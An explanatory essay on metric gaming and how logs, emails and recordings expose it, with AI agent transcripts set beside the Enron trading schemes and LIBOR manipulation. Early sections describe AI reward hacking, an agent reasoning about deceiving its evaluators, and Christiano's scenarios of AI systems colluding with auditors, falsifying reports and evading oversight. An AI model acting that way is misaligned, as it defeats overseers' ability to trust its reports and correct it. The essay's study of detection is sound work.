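# Digital Records as Evidence of Metric Gaming, and How Much of Them Anyone Can Review

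## What is metric gaming, and what could a complete log add?

Metric gaming means making a measured figure look better in ways that do not serve the goal it is meant to track. Suppose a city judges its police chief by the number of burglaries that residents report. The chief can lower that number by preventing burglaries, but also by having officers talk victims out of filing a report or record a break-in as lost property. A mayor who sees only the monthly total cannot tell which of these happened.

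The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes over-optimisation as pushing on a useful metric until further pushing achieves nothing or does damage. This can happen without anyone cheating, as when a police force puts so many officers on burglary that other crimes go unsolved. Metric gaming is narrower, because the person or system reaches the figure in a way that bypasses the metric's purpose. It need not break any rule, which is one reason disputes about it so often depend on what someone knew and intended. When an AI system games its score, researchers usually call this reward hacking. The system gets a high mark from its scorer, the program or model that decides whether it passed, without doing the task as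 its designers intended.

### Records, and what people use them for

Emails, chats and memos preserve what people wrote to one another, sometimes with their reasons. Phone recordings do the same for speech, including remarks the speakers might never have written down. Transaction records (trades, payments, entries in a police database) cover events more evenly than conversation does but rarely include anyone's reasons. Many of these records are logs, meaning a machine makes them automatically as events happen.

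AI agents have added another kind of record. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools to complete a task, and its transcript is the log of one run, made up of the instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that arises from the use of an AI system, including timestamps and error codes. In a transcript, the reasoning often appears beside the action that followed it, and no human employee leaves a record quite like this. A bank may hold a trader's orders, chats and calls, but not what he thought between them. How far to trust an agent's written reasoning as an account of why it acted is a separate question.

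People use such records for detection, reconstruction and proof. In detection, a record makes someone suspicious who wasn't before. In reconstruction, an investigator uses records to establish what happened. In proof, people use a record to settle a dispute.

The police chief's case needs detection, reconstruction and proof. A clerk detects a discrepancy when she notices that burglary reports have halved while emergency calls about break-ins have held steady. She cannot yet explain it, since residents may now be calling twice about the same break-in. An auditor can then use duty logs and call recordings to reconstruct what happened, following one call to one officer and then to one entry marked as lost property. Proof requires more, because the chief may say that tired officers made honest mistakes. An email from the chief telling officers to record break-ins as lost property would rebut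 that.

With AI agents, the dispute is more often about what the task allowed. An agent asked to fix a software bug may work out the fix itself or copy a later fix from the project's version history, and its score is the same either way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite this case among others to argue that a test score shows only the result, and that the log is needed to see how the agent reached it. They add that deciding whether an agent hacked its reward requires the full set of instructions it received. Copying from the history may be cheating under one set of instructions and reasonable under another. The instructions can also be hard to reassemble, because they come partly from the test's designers, partly from the software around the model and partly from the company that supplies the model.

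Some conduct leaves no trace in the result. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that reasons about deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its answer is identical to that of an agent that never considered deception, so a reviewer could tell them apart only from the log.

A record that helps detect metric gaming may not help reconstruct or prove it. A crude statistic may prompt an inquiry without proving anything, while a conclusive record may go unread for years. People remember the phone recordings of Enron's electricity traders, and the chats of the bank staff who rigged the benchmark interest rate LIBOR, as proof. Such records may or may not have also prompted anyone to investigate, so the later sections test each case against all three uses.

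### The worry that gives the question its weight

A dishonest burglary count does limited harm. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, described a larger worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected a slower kind of failure, rather than one malicious machine catching its makers by surprise.

Christiano argues that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep those that work, but someone who wants to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such quick test and has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them to live well, and between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Institutions already lean towards the goals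 that are easier to measure. Machine learning will widen the gap, he argues, because it searches through enormous numbers of possible strategies for whatever improves the measured result.

People will try to steer this process with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and over time the proxies will become less accurate. Christiano's policing example resembles the burglary count. Law enforcement reduces complaints and raises the public's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by creating a false sense of security, suppressing complaints and hiding information about its failures, which corrupts the records that would expose the gaming.

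Christiano grants that people can deal with poor measures for a time as they have in the past, by noticing problems, improving the proxy and adding restrictions. But he thinks these repairs will eventually become too complex for unaided human reasoning. He expects people to hand the work to systems that also learn by trial and error, and those systems to pursue measurable goals of their own. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and he accepts that there would be legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of corporate shareholders or corrupt officials.

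The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while good behaviour brings it. Christiano argues that any effort to find and remove them depends on the overseer knowing more than the system it oversees. Once the overseer no longer does, the system can avoid detection. Automating the overseer does not obviously help, since an automated overseer is under the same pressure to seek influence.

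Christiano's essay proposes a mechanism but provides no measurements. He says that his concerns are not new and that he does not know how often influence-seeking would arise. The mechanism bears mainly on detection, and a 2021 interview with Christiano on the podcast AXRP shows why the timing of detection matters. He said that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it and it could stop them from undoing what they have done, so the changes eventually become permanent. Proof that arrives years late is still of some use against a bank, because a court can fine it, but it would be much less useful in the situation Christiano describes.

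### Auditors and recordings in Christiano's second story

The 2019 essay mentions audits and records only in passing, but Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), an informal piece of speculative fiction with his own commentary, spends a good part of its length on them. "Outer" alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people want.

In the story, AI systems come to run factories, shipping and finance. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results. Some early episodes are clear cases of metric gaming. An automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent fourth-quarter results that aren't backed by revenue. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, which the client discovers when trying to withdraw the money. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but falsify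 the messages coming out of it so that all appears well.

In the story, people fix these problems fairly easily at first. When a later audit corrects an earlier one, the corrected figures count and the system receives a large penalty. People also audit the auditors. Cameras in the auditors' offices and recordings of their email traffic would catch anyone who threatened them, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others record the tampering. Many people now place a similar hope in logs, and in the story this approach works for a while.

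A complete log stops being useful when people no longer understand the activity they are recording. Most factories now make components for other factories. Inspectors can take a component apart, or trace a machine along its supply chain, and still not learn what it is for. Some AI auditors report that nothing is wrong. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a person would follow, so their verdicts are uninformative too. Machines also built the sensors and the network that stores the data. The final breakdown does not appear in any report.

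The Ponzi scheme was discovered when a client asked for his money, an event outside the reporting system, and the corrections that follow depend on people eventually finding out. The penalty for fraud teaches the AI systems to avoid whatever people will later recognise as fraud, which they can do either by acting honestly or by committing fraud that nobody will ever recognise.

The story is a thought experiment, and Christiano says it is not his forecast. He made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Its records come from cameras, sensors, account books and emails, which capture behaviour from outside. Nobody in it reads a step-by-step log of an AI system's reasoning and actions, so the story doesn't show what such a log could add.

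### Two opposing expectations

Some people expect that such logs will make AI systems much easier to expose than human traders. If an agent acts only through its tools and the software around it records every call, it can't avoid leaving evidence the way a trader can by talking to someone in person. Its written reasoning may also show what it intends before its actions do. Investigators can rerun the agent on the same task to see whether it takes the same shortcut, which they can't do with a trader. Dubois and colleagues, for example, give agents ten attempts at each of 40 security puzzles. Kirgis and colleagues also think that reading a few logs closely yields more than spending the same money on further test runs.

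Others expect metric gaming to become harder to expose, because nobody can read the whole record. In the same security exercise, each attempt could run to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, call it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection. They advise researchers to read a sample, and only the beginning and end of some transcripts in it. Sampling is a sensible way to learn how a model usually behaves, but much weaker protection against rare behavior. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk, Christiano also points out that AI systems may think very quickly, be very numerous and have seen far more data about their field than any person, so people would struggle to follow what was happening even with the record in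 front of them.

These expectations mostly concern different uses of a record, so they conflict less than they seem to. A fuller log gives an investigator who already suspects gaming more evidence to reconstruct what happened and prove it. It helps with detection only if a person or program reads the right part. The real disagreement is therefore about AI reviewers, meaning AI models that read logs and flag or summarise what they find. Kirgis and colleagues are fairly confident in them because they think looking for one specific behaviour in a text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They concede that having the best models read million-token logs several times can cost too much. Dubois and colleagues are more guarded. They find the performance of AI reviewers promising for some signals, such as explicit signs of reward hacking, but warn that it varies with the context.

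Three measures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of relevant records that the search finds. Precision is the share of the records it returns that are relevant. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent records that it flags.

Dubois and colleagues ran into the problem of recall when they looked for transcripts in which an agent had refused to continue its task. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few cases. Reading by hand then showed that models word their refusals in many ways, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The search results alone would have made refusals seem rarer than they were.

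How much each measure matters depends on the purpose of the search. For a rare event that is easy to confirm, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise a search that misses as little as possible, with people checking each hit afterwards. Estimating how much a behaviour affects an agent's success requires limiting wrong flags as well as misses. Even in the database case, checking hits uses up review capacity, the number of records that people can read and judge in a given time. When nearly every record is innocent, a screen with a low false alarm rate can still exhaust that capacity.

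## What did the memos, emails and recordings show at Enron?

The phone recordings of Enron's traders were the last important evidence about the traders to reach the public. They came out in 2004, nearly four years after a California utility described some of the traders' schemes to the federal regulator. Enron, a Houston company, was the largest US trader of electricity and natural gas until it went bankrupt in December 2001.

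### Two schemes and the payments they gamed

California opened its wholesale electricity trade to competition in 1998. The California Power Exchange ran auctions for the next day's power, and the California Independent System Operator (ISO) ran most of the grid and balanced supply and demand. Companies using the grid sent the ISO a schedule for the following day, showing how much power they would supply and how much their customers would use in each area. The ISO used these schedules to work out which lines would be overloaded. Some payments therefore depended on what a company had scheduled, whether or not any electricity moved.

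The scheme traders called Death Star gamed the payment for relieving congestion. When the schedules put more power on a line than it could carry, the ISO paid companies to schedule power in the opposite direction, because the two flows offset each other. Enron would schedule such a counterflow and collect the payment, but it would also schedule the same power back to its starting point over lines outside the ISO's control, some of which belonged to city utilities. Because the route began and ended in the same place, no power moved and the line was as crowded as before.

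Ricochet, also known as megawatt laundering, gamed a price cap. In the summer of 2000 the ISO capped what it paid for last-minute power from California plants at $750 per megawatt-hour, then $500 and later $250. The cap did not cover power from other states. Enron would buy power in California the day before, send it to a partner outside the state for a fee, and sell it back to the ISO as an import. By then the ISO would pay almost any price to avoid a blackout. *Enron gouged $1.1 billion, utility says*, in The Seattle Times, describes one such deal in which Enron bought power for almost nothing, sold it at $750 a megawatt and made about $223,000 in a day.

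The fullest official account of the schemes is *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), the final staff report of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales. The report describes false scheduling beyond Enron. California's own utilities habitually understated their demand to hold down the auction price, and at least one seller told the staff that the ISO had created a fictitious delivery point so that its schedule would balance. Because false information was so common, an odd schedule was weak evidence of why a company had submitted it.

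### Who noticed, and what happened next

The first warning came on 25 May 1999, when Enron scheduled 2,900 megawatts across a line to Nevada that had 15 megawatts available. The schedule triggered the ISO's congestion procedures, the Power Exchange investigated, and Enron paid a settlement. Later schedules of this kind were harder to spot because the traders had partners schedule parts of each transaction and used lines that the ISO did not run.

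Southern California Edison, one of the state's three big private utilities, set up its own market-monitoring team in 1998 to protect itself. The team noticed the pattern in 2000 by watching the market, without knowing the traders' nicknames for it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FERC Told by Edison of Market Rigging by Enron* (2002). On 17 August 2000, 21 months before the public saw any of Enron's internal documents, Edison gave FERC's investigators a list of suspected abuses that included deliberate congestion and megawatt laundering.

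*Committee Staff Investigation of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Enron* (2002), by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, traces FERC's delay in investigating Enron through the agency's own orders and correspondence. The report is scathing about the agency, but its dates are hard to dispute. FERC's investigators had about three months and no subpoena power. On 1 November 2000 they reported that sellers had the potential to manipulate prices but that the evidence did not show whether any particular company had done so, and they offered to keep looking. The commission changed the market's rules but left individual companies alone for another 15 months, even though the ISO sent it a study in February 2001 of the bidding of 15 companies, including Enron.

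The attorneys general of California, Oregon and Washington began investigating in January 2001. Enron refused to produce the documents they needed, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

Enron's collapse, which began with its accounts, finally prompted FERC to act. Short sellers and financial journalists had been questioning the company's profits for months, working mainly from its published filings. In October 2001 Enron announced a large quarterly loss, and newspaper reports about partnerships run by its finance chief led to a securities inquiry and a restatement of several years' profits. In August, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, had written to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, to warn him of an accounting scandal. Enron had its usual law firm look into her concerns, and the public learned of the letter only in January 2002, by which time the auditor, Arthur Andersen,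 had destroyed many of its Enron papers. Watkins had detected the problem from inside the company, but her letter played no part in exposing the accounts to outsiders.

That same January, senators pressed FERC's chairman, Pat Wood, to find out whether traders had rigged the power market. FERC's inquiry began on 13 February 2002. Wood told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, at its hearing *Energy Market Manipulation* (2002), that the inquiry grew out of a promise he had made to the senators.

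### The lawyers' memos

On 3 October 2000, outside attorneys and senior Enron lawyers spent a day with the company's traders in Portland, Oregon, to prepare Enron's response to subpoenas from California's utility regulator. Two of the lawyers, Christian Yoder and Stephen Hall, then wrote a memo, dated 6 December 2000, describing Death Star, Ricochet and other trading strategies and the penalties available under the ISO's rules. Enron eventually gave the memo to FERC, which published it on 6 May 2002.

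The memo was a good reconstruction of what the traders had been doing, because its writers could ask them. The writers said Enron was paid under Death Star "without actually moving any energy or relieving congestion", in a passage quoted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

It also helped investigators detect similar conduct at other companies. Two days after publishing it, FERC's staff asked more than 130 sellers about the strategies and required an officer of each to admit or deny under oath that the company had used them. The California ISO (2002) searched scheduling data it already held for the practices the lawyers had described, and identified three other companies, Powerex, Coral Power and Sempra Energy Trading, as the largest recipients of revenue from congestion schemes. The sworn answers were less useful. FERC's staff complained that some companies read the questions so narrowly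 that Enron could have denied using its own strategies by reading them the same way.

The memo was open to challenge as proof of wrongdoing. Hall told senators that his supervisor had edited it to emphasise how deceptive some strategies were, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*. Richard Sanders, an Enron lawyer who said he had quickly ordered the practices stopped, was not confident that the memo described them accurately. Other company lawyers had disputed Hall's account in a second document, which FERC also released. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Did Enron Trading Ploys Cross Line?* that many market experts doubted the trading was criminal. Gary Ackerman, who ran a power traders' association, called most of it "pure arbitrage", meaning the ordinary business of buying where prices are low and selling where they are high.

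Ackerman's defence works best for Ricochet, in which real power changed hands, although FERC's staff rejected it there too because the sellers were exploiting a buyer who could not refuse. It does not work for a schedule that the trader knows to be false. Timothy Belden, who had run Enron's Western trading desk, pleaded guilty in October 2002 to conspiring to commit wire fraud. Jeffrey Richter, who managed its short-term California trading, also pleaded guilty, in February 2003. He admitted that he and colleagues had knowingly misstated how much power they would deliver and where, and had offered the ISO reserves they did not have.

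### What the emails added

FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) put the electronic records of its inquiry at more than 2 terabytes, contributed by at least 200 companies and public bodies. The commission published most of the material on 26 March 2003 so that the public could see the evidence behind its decisions. FERC describes the archive as holding 92% of Enron's staff emails, more than 150,000 scanned pages and 40 transcripts, but does not say how many emails that is.

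The release also put employees' private details online. FERC took the emails down on 7 April 2003, and companies and individuals asked it to remove 124,697 different documents permanently. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) records that a staff team needed until February 2004 to review them. The team cleared about 95,600 for release and held back about 29,100, including spam, home telephone numbers and performance reviews. The review took more than nine months, although the team was only deciding which documents were private.

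It is less clear how FERC searched the emails for evidence. Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, tried to reconstruct the searches FERC staff might have run. She also notes that the archive became the first large collection of real work correspondence open to researchers, who later used it to test search methods.

The emails mattered most where the transactions were ambiguous. In one Enron scheme, Get Shorty, traders sold the ISO reserve capacity (power plants kept on standby for emergencies) a day ahead and bought it back more cheaply the next day. The rules allowed this if the seller had the capacity, but Enron often did not and made up the source. The trades look the same in the data either way, and the ISO's analysts found it hard to tell whether the reserves had existed, especially when they came from outside California.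 An Enron email of 11 January 2000 made the company's plans clear by describing how the traders would bid without the necessary resources. Another totaled the takings for May 2000, about $1.07 million, and divided them between Enron and four partners.

The question was much harder to answer for Sempra without such a message. Sempra had sold back about $13 million of reserves, compared with Enron's $5 million, and it denied using the strategy. FERC's staff thought the denial was evasive, but they could not tell from the transactions alone whether Sempra had owned the capacity.

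The records also contradicted a denial by the city of Glendale, California, which told FERC that it had not knowingly taken part in the schemes. An Enron email from February 2000 described profit-sharing deals with Glendale's staff and noted that the staff's manager wanted to do them at every opportunity. An internal review at Glendale then found two memos, one from Enron and one from Coral, that set out many of the strategies and the steps the city should take.

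The emails and memos could not show how much damage the traders had done, and FERC's staff found no reliable way to match particular trades to particular schemes. In a scheme called load shift, Enron overstated demand in southern California and understated it in the north, so that the main lines between them looked overloaded. It had paid $3.6 million for rights that earned money whenever one of those lines was congested, and they brought in about $33 million in July and August 2000 alone. The documents proved that Enron had tried to manipulate the price of congestion, but the staff found from market data that the scheme had generally failed, because the bidding of two large utilities was setting that price. Someone who had only the documents and the earnings figures would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

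### The recordings

Trading firms commonly record their traders' calls, because a deal made by phone is a contract and the recording settles any dispute about its terms. Enron routinely recorded its calls, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *New Tapes Reveal More Evidence of Power Scheming by Enron*. The FBI seized tapes during its criminal investigation, and in 2004 a party with a strong reason to listen to them obtained them.

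Snohomish County Public Utility District, north of Seattle, had cancelled a nine-year contract with Enron in November 2001, and Enron wanted a $122 million cancellation fee. Snohomish might avoid paying if it proved that Enron had manipulated the market, so it offered to transcribe the tapes for the Justice Department in exchange for copies. It published the first of them in the spring of 2004.

The callers say things that no trading record would contain. One trader tells a new employee, "If the line's not congested, then I just look to congest it." In another call, which FERC later published and the Las Vegas Sun quoted, a Redding city official and an Enron trader choose a name for a congestion scheme. The official thinks of "project loop" but does not want that to get out, and the trader suggests Death Star. FERC's staff had already concluded from emails that Redding took part knowingly,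 and the call supports that conclusion.

The tapes are weaker evidence of what the schemes achieved. Traders laughed about causing blackouts, but FERC's staff had found in 2003 that no practice described in the memos contributed to any. That finding does not settle whether Enron caused blackouts, because the traders also talked about shutting down generators, which is a different practice. Snohomish claimed that Enron had made more than $1.1 billion by manipulation and had manipulated the market in 88% of its trading from January 2000 to June 2001. It reached the first figure by comparing traders' financial sheets with accounting data. Snohomish was a litigant with $122 million at stake, and its claims imply that it could link trades to schemes more precisely than FERC's staff had been able to.

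Maria Cantwell, a senator from Washington state, said that FERC had tried to keep Snohomish from obtaining the tapes and to exclude them from its Enron case. FERC's spokesman said the charge that it had tried to quash information was baseless. Cantwell's office gives her side of what followed in *FERC Admits Value of Enron Tapes, Despite Initial Resistance*. She and another senator wrote to Wood in July 2004, and he committed $800,000 to processing the recordings. In 2005 FERC's staff testified that many of the conversations clarified what the traders had intended. Patrick Crowley, a FERC economist, counted at least 1,500 conversations in which traders broke federal rules or discussed doing so, and said that the review had "only scratched the surface".

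FERC's spokesman answered that Crowley meant the volume of the tapes, not their value, and that it was unclear whether they added to what the commission had known for years. The memos, the emails and two guilty pleas had indeed already established how the schemes worked. But to escape its contract, Snohomish had to show that Enron had acted fraudulently, and a trader's own explanation of a deal was more useful for that than another description of the method.

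The recordings played no part in detection, though Enron's lawyers had listened to some of them early. FERC's staff produced an October 2001 memo in which Enron's lawyers, preparing for litigation over the power market, wrote, "We have already heard several conversations that should not be produced." It is unclear from that sentence alone whether they thought the calls were too damaging or merely outside what the other side had requested. Cantwell's office took it as an admission that the tapes were incriminating. The lawyers had identified those conversations more than two years before Snohomish published any recordings.

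## What did the LIBOR chats show, and why did nobody act on them sooner?

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to track what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders and traders worldwide wrote it into their contracts, so a company might pay LIBOR plus 2% on a loan. Enron's traders had gamed payments that someone else calculated from their schedules, but the banks behind LIBOR supplied the figure itself, and some of the staff who supplied it made money when it moved.

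### How one submission could move the rate

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, ran LIBOR. It chose a panel of banks for each currency, with 16 each for the dollar, sterling and the yen. Just after 11 each morning, every bank submitted the interest rate at which it could borrow for each of 15 periods, from overnight to a year. The BBA's agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest to get that day's rate.

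A bank could submit a LIBOR rate without having borrowed at it. Leggatt (2025), in the UK Supreme Court judgment *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, explains why the submission was a matter of opinion. At any moment lenders might offer different rates for loans of different sizes. In a quiet market there might be no offers at all, and the bank's submitter had to estimate a rate from other prices or from what brokers said.

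The same judgment describes an example from a US case. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the London colleague who made the bank's dollar submissions. The traders dealt in derivatives, which here were contracts whose value depended on an interest rate. They were due to receive payments tied to one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion, so Connolly wanted the rate higher. The colleague had expected to submit 4.29%, but he submitted 4.295% and told Connolly, "we went in 295 for u".

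Eight submissions remained after the trimming, Deutsche Bank's at 4.295% and seven others at 4.29%. Their average set LIBOR at 4.29063% instead of 4.29%, a rise of about a sixteenth of a basis point. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%. On $15 billion, the traders' counterparties had to pay roughly $7,800 more in interest for a month.

Some traders had far more at stake. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator at the time set out its case against the Swiss bank UBS, describes a yen trader whose contracts on 29 June 2009 gained or lost $2 million for each basis point the rate moved. A move of a sixteenth of a basis point would have been worth $125,000 to him.

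Discarding the highest and lowest submissions gave only limited protection against a false one. Suppose eight banks submit 0.60%, 0.61%, 0.62% and so on up to 0.67%. The two lowest and two highest drop out, and the other four average 0.635%. If the bank at 0.63% submits 0.70% instead, its figure drops out, but the bank at 0.66% moves into the middle group and the average rises to 0.6425%. Two or more banks acting together could raise it further.

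### Lowballing and trading requests

Banks distorted their submissions for two reasons. The first arose in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when a bank that reported higher borrowing costs than its rivals looked as if it was in trouble. Some banks therefore submitted rates that were too low, which regulators call lowballing. An outsider could suspect lowballing by comparing a bank's submissions with what it was visibly paying to borrow elsewhere.

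The other reason was trading profit, as at Deutsche Bank. A trader might want a high rate one day and a low one the next, depending on contracts that outsiders could not see. As Leggatt points out, nobody could tell from the submitted rate that a trader had influenced it. The best evidence was what traders and submitters had said to one another.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012 over both practices. It fined UBS £160 million that December and published similar findings against the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in February 2013. It considered UBS's misconduct much more serious than Barclays' because it involved more people and currencies, and because UBS rewarded outside brokers for their help.

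### What UBS's staff wrote down

The Financial Services Authority's *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* reports at least 2,000 documented requests for improper submissions between 2005 and 2010. At least 45 people took part in the requests or knew about them. Most of the requests concerned the yen. UBS's traders made more than 800 of these to colleagues, more than 80 to traders at other banks, and more than 1,000 to brokers, who passed them on or gave the panel banks misleading market information. The FSA counted requests rather than messages, so one message asking for a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate counted as two.

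The messages leave little doubt about what the traders wanted. In January 2007 a trader asked a manager to keep two of the yen rates up, and the manager replied, "standing order, sir". In June 2009 one of the bank's submitters asked colleagues for their preferences about EURIBOR, LIBOR's euro counterpart, in a chat group with 58 participants. A manager privately warned him to be careful, and the submitter agreed that they should not have discussed it on a public chat. The FSA found that at least 70 more UBS staff were on the open chats and group emails where people discussed such requests.

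Staff also made requests aloud, which the FSA couldn't count, so it couldn't clear the submissions for which it had found no message. It concluded that every submission in a currency and period that UBS traded was at risk of improper influence. It did not work out how much UBS had gained.

Some traders also tried to avoid notice. In the summer of 2009 a yen trader planned a sharp fall in six-month LIBOR, and a broker warned him that a sudden drop would look "v fishy". The trader said he would stagger it, and UBS lowered its submission by one or two basis points every few business days. That September UBS moved the job of submitting from traders to treasury staff. Traders then passed off requests as "market colour", the ordinary market news they were supposed to give treasury staff. The FSA identified at least 15 plainly improper communications of this kind.

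### Why UBS's own checks missed them

UBS's internal auditors examined the business five times during those six years and reported nothing about the manipulation. None of the audits considered how the bank arrived at its submissions, according to the Financial Services Authority, so the auditors had little reason to open the chats about them. In early 2009 the auditors knew that the BBA's committee wanted banks to audit the submission process. They read the written procedures and some weekly reports, and recommended no changes.

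UBS's lawyers and compliance staff had looked at the submissions more directly in 2008, after critical press coverage. They asked the man who had made the bank's dollar submissions to analyse whether those submissions moved with its trading positions. He found no link, but he did not report that he had received a trader's request during the period he was analysing and had turned it down. His test also compared the submissions with the bank's net position, in which one trader's contracts can cancel out another's, so a trader could gain from a submission even when the bank as a whole appeared to have no stake in it.

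The review led to a weekly check that flagged submissions at least 10 basis points away from a benchmark, such as the bank's average cost of funds. Traders often asked for changes of one or two basis points, and the check never caught a manipulated submission. All four managers responsible for overseeing the process already knew about the manipulation.

People, including managers, read the messages at the time. Many of them saw the requests as normal business, and several were making requests themselves. UBS had the evidence it needed, but it had nobody who was both independent and curious enough to look for it.

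### What started the inquiry

On 16 April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks' submissions looked too low beside market data on the rates they were paying on other short-term debt, which suggested lowballing. The article ended by citing a Bank for International Settlements report that said banks might also submit false rates to profit from derivatives. Two UBS employees discussed the article that day, and one called it "great". About two hours later they agreed on a higher sterling submission because one of them, a manager, wanted it.

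The article caught the attention of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. The CFTC had a clear legal basis for asking questions, because it enforces a law against false reporting and oversees the Chicago exchange where LIBOR-linked contracts traded. It contacted the FSA at the end of April 2008. After a second Journal article named particular banks, it contacted the FSA again in late June and asked for help getting information from the BBA and some panel banks.

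By May 2009 the CFTC had sent information requests to several banks. Some banks later gave the FSA clear evidence of misconduct, and the FSA opened its own formal investigations. The chats became useful at this stage because they showed the requests behind individual submissions and documented the trading manipulation, which the published rates could not reveal. They had played no part in prompting the inquiry, although UBS's chats went back to 2005. The yen trader ran his campaign of staggered cuts in July and August 2009, after a regulator had questioned UBS about LIBOR, and UBS staff were still making requests about submissions in 2010.

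### What the regulator found in its own files

After it was fined, Barclays told a parliamentary committee that it had been in touch with the Financial Services Authority (FSA) about lowballing 13 times in 2007 and 2008. The FSA's chairman asked the agency's internal auditors what else it had received. The FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013) describes how they searched the agency's records, which did not include the banks' internal chats.

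The auditors used software to search 17 million documents and emails, dating from January 2007 to May 2009, for the letters "IBOR", which appear in both LIBOR and EURIBOR. About 97,000 documents contained them, and the team read these one by one. They identified 74 sets of communications, each anything from a single note to a long exchange of emails. The auditors judged that 26 of the sets, mostly from April to June 2008, referred directly to lowballing. The other 48 could be read as referring to it. Thirty of the 74 came from financial firms and 18 were market updates from the Bank of England. The rest were mainly internal notes, press articles and exchanges with other bodies.

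The auditors also searched the 97,000 documents for any mention of manipulation by traders and found none. UBS's records from the same period, however, contain more than 450 requests about the yen rate that one trader made in 2007 alone. Reading the FSA's files more carefully at the time could have exposed lowballing sooner, but not the trading requests.

The auditors' search missed at least one of the 13 contacts that Barclays had already listed. FSA staff had made no record of one potentially significant conversation with Barclays. The FSA had also deleted the mailboxes of some former employees six months after they left, under its retention policy at the time. The software could not read 31,123 password-protected files, and its search of sound recordings was unreliable.

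### Why the FSA did not connect the warnings

Each warning had an innocent explanation that was partly true. During the crisis, banks had almost stopped lending to one another for longer periods, so LIBOR would have drifted away from other interest rates even if every bank had been honest. Some respected institutions also gave reassurance, including the International Monetary Fund, which said in October 2008 that dollar LIBOR remained an accurate measure of a typical creditworthy bank's borrowing costs. The internal auditors accepted that market conditions explained some of the gap, but criticised the FSA for assuming that they explained all of it, particularly from April 2008.

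The way information was shared made a pattern harder to notice. A remark about LIBOR might take up a sentence or two in a long market update sent to dozens of people, and senior managers received hundreds of emails a day. The two clearest warnings were phone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008, which the bank's supervisors did not escalate. In October 2007, the team supervising Barclays had four staff and half a manager's time, and its main concern was whether banks would survive.

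The FSA also saw LIBOR as someone else's responsibility. Submitting a rate was not a regulated activity under British law, and the BBA oversaw the process. The FSA had power over the general conduct of the firms it regulated, though, and later fined the banks on that basis. In the spring of 2008 it focused on the BBA's review of how LIBOR worked, which proposed improvements but did not say whether any bank had lowballed. When the CFTC raised the second Journal article, FSA staff drafted a note questioning the accuracy of the newspaper's analysis.

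Another possible explanation is that the regulator did not want to know. In November 2008 another British agency, the Office of Fair Trading, told the FSA that it was thinking of looking into LIBOR. The FSA's chief executive replied in January 2009 that he would not encourage an investigation at that time. One reason he gave was that announcing it might affect financial stability. The FSA did not mention that it was already helping the CFTC with its inquiry. FSA managers denied having turned a blind eye, and the auditors said they could not recreate the mindset of the time.

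The auditors were judging their own employer, but they published the relevant parts of all 74 sets, with some names and figures removed, so readers can judge for themselves how obvious the warnings were. They found no sign that the FSA had considered questioning individual banks before the CFTC's request in June 2008. They thought the FSA's investigations might have finished several months sooner if it had started between April and June, which is a modest gain given that the first fine came four years after the first article.

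### How the courts read the same messages

Between 2013 and 2019 Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Two pleaded guilty, juries convicted seven, and the other 11 were acquitted, including six brokers accused of conspiring with Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. The messages recorded traders asking for helpful rates, so the courts had little difficulty establishing that they had done so. The courts disagreed about whether such a request made the resulting submission false.

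In January 2022, a federal appeals court reversed the US convictions of Connolly, who sent the Deutsche Bank email, and his colleague Gavin Black. According to *United States v. Connolly* (2022), on the legal website Justia, prosecutors had produced no evidence that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the submitted rates the traders influenced. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the prosecution had assumed there was one true rate at any moment, generated by the bank's pricing software. The evidence showed that loans made on the same day carried different rates depending on their size. "We went in 295 for u" explains why the bank chose 4.295%, but does not establish that it could only have borrowed at 4.29%.

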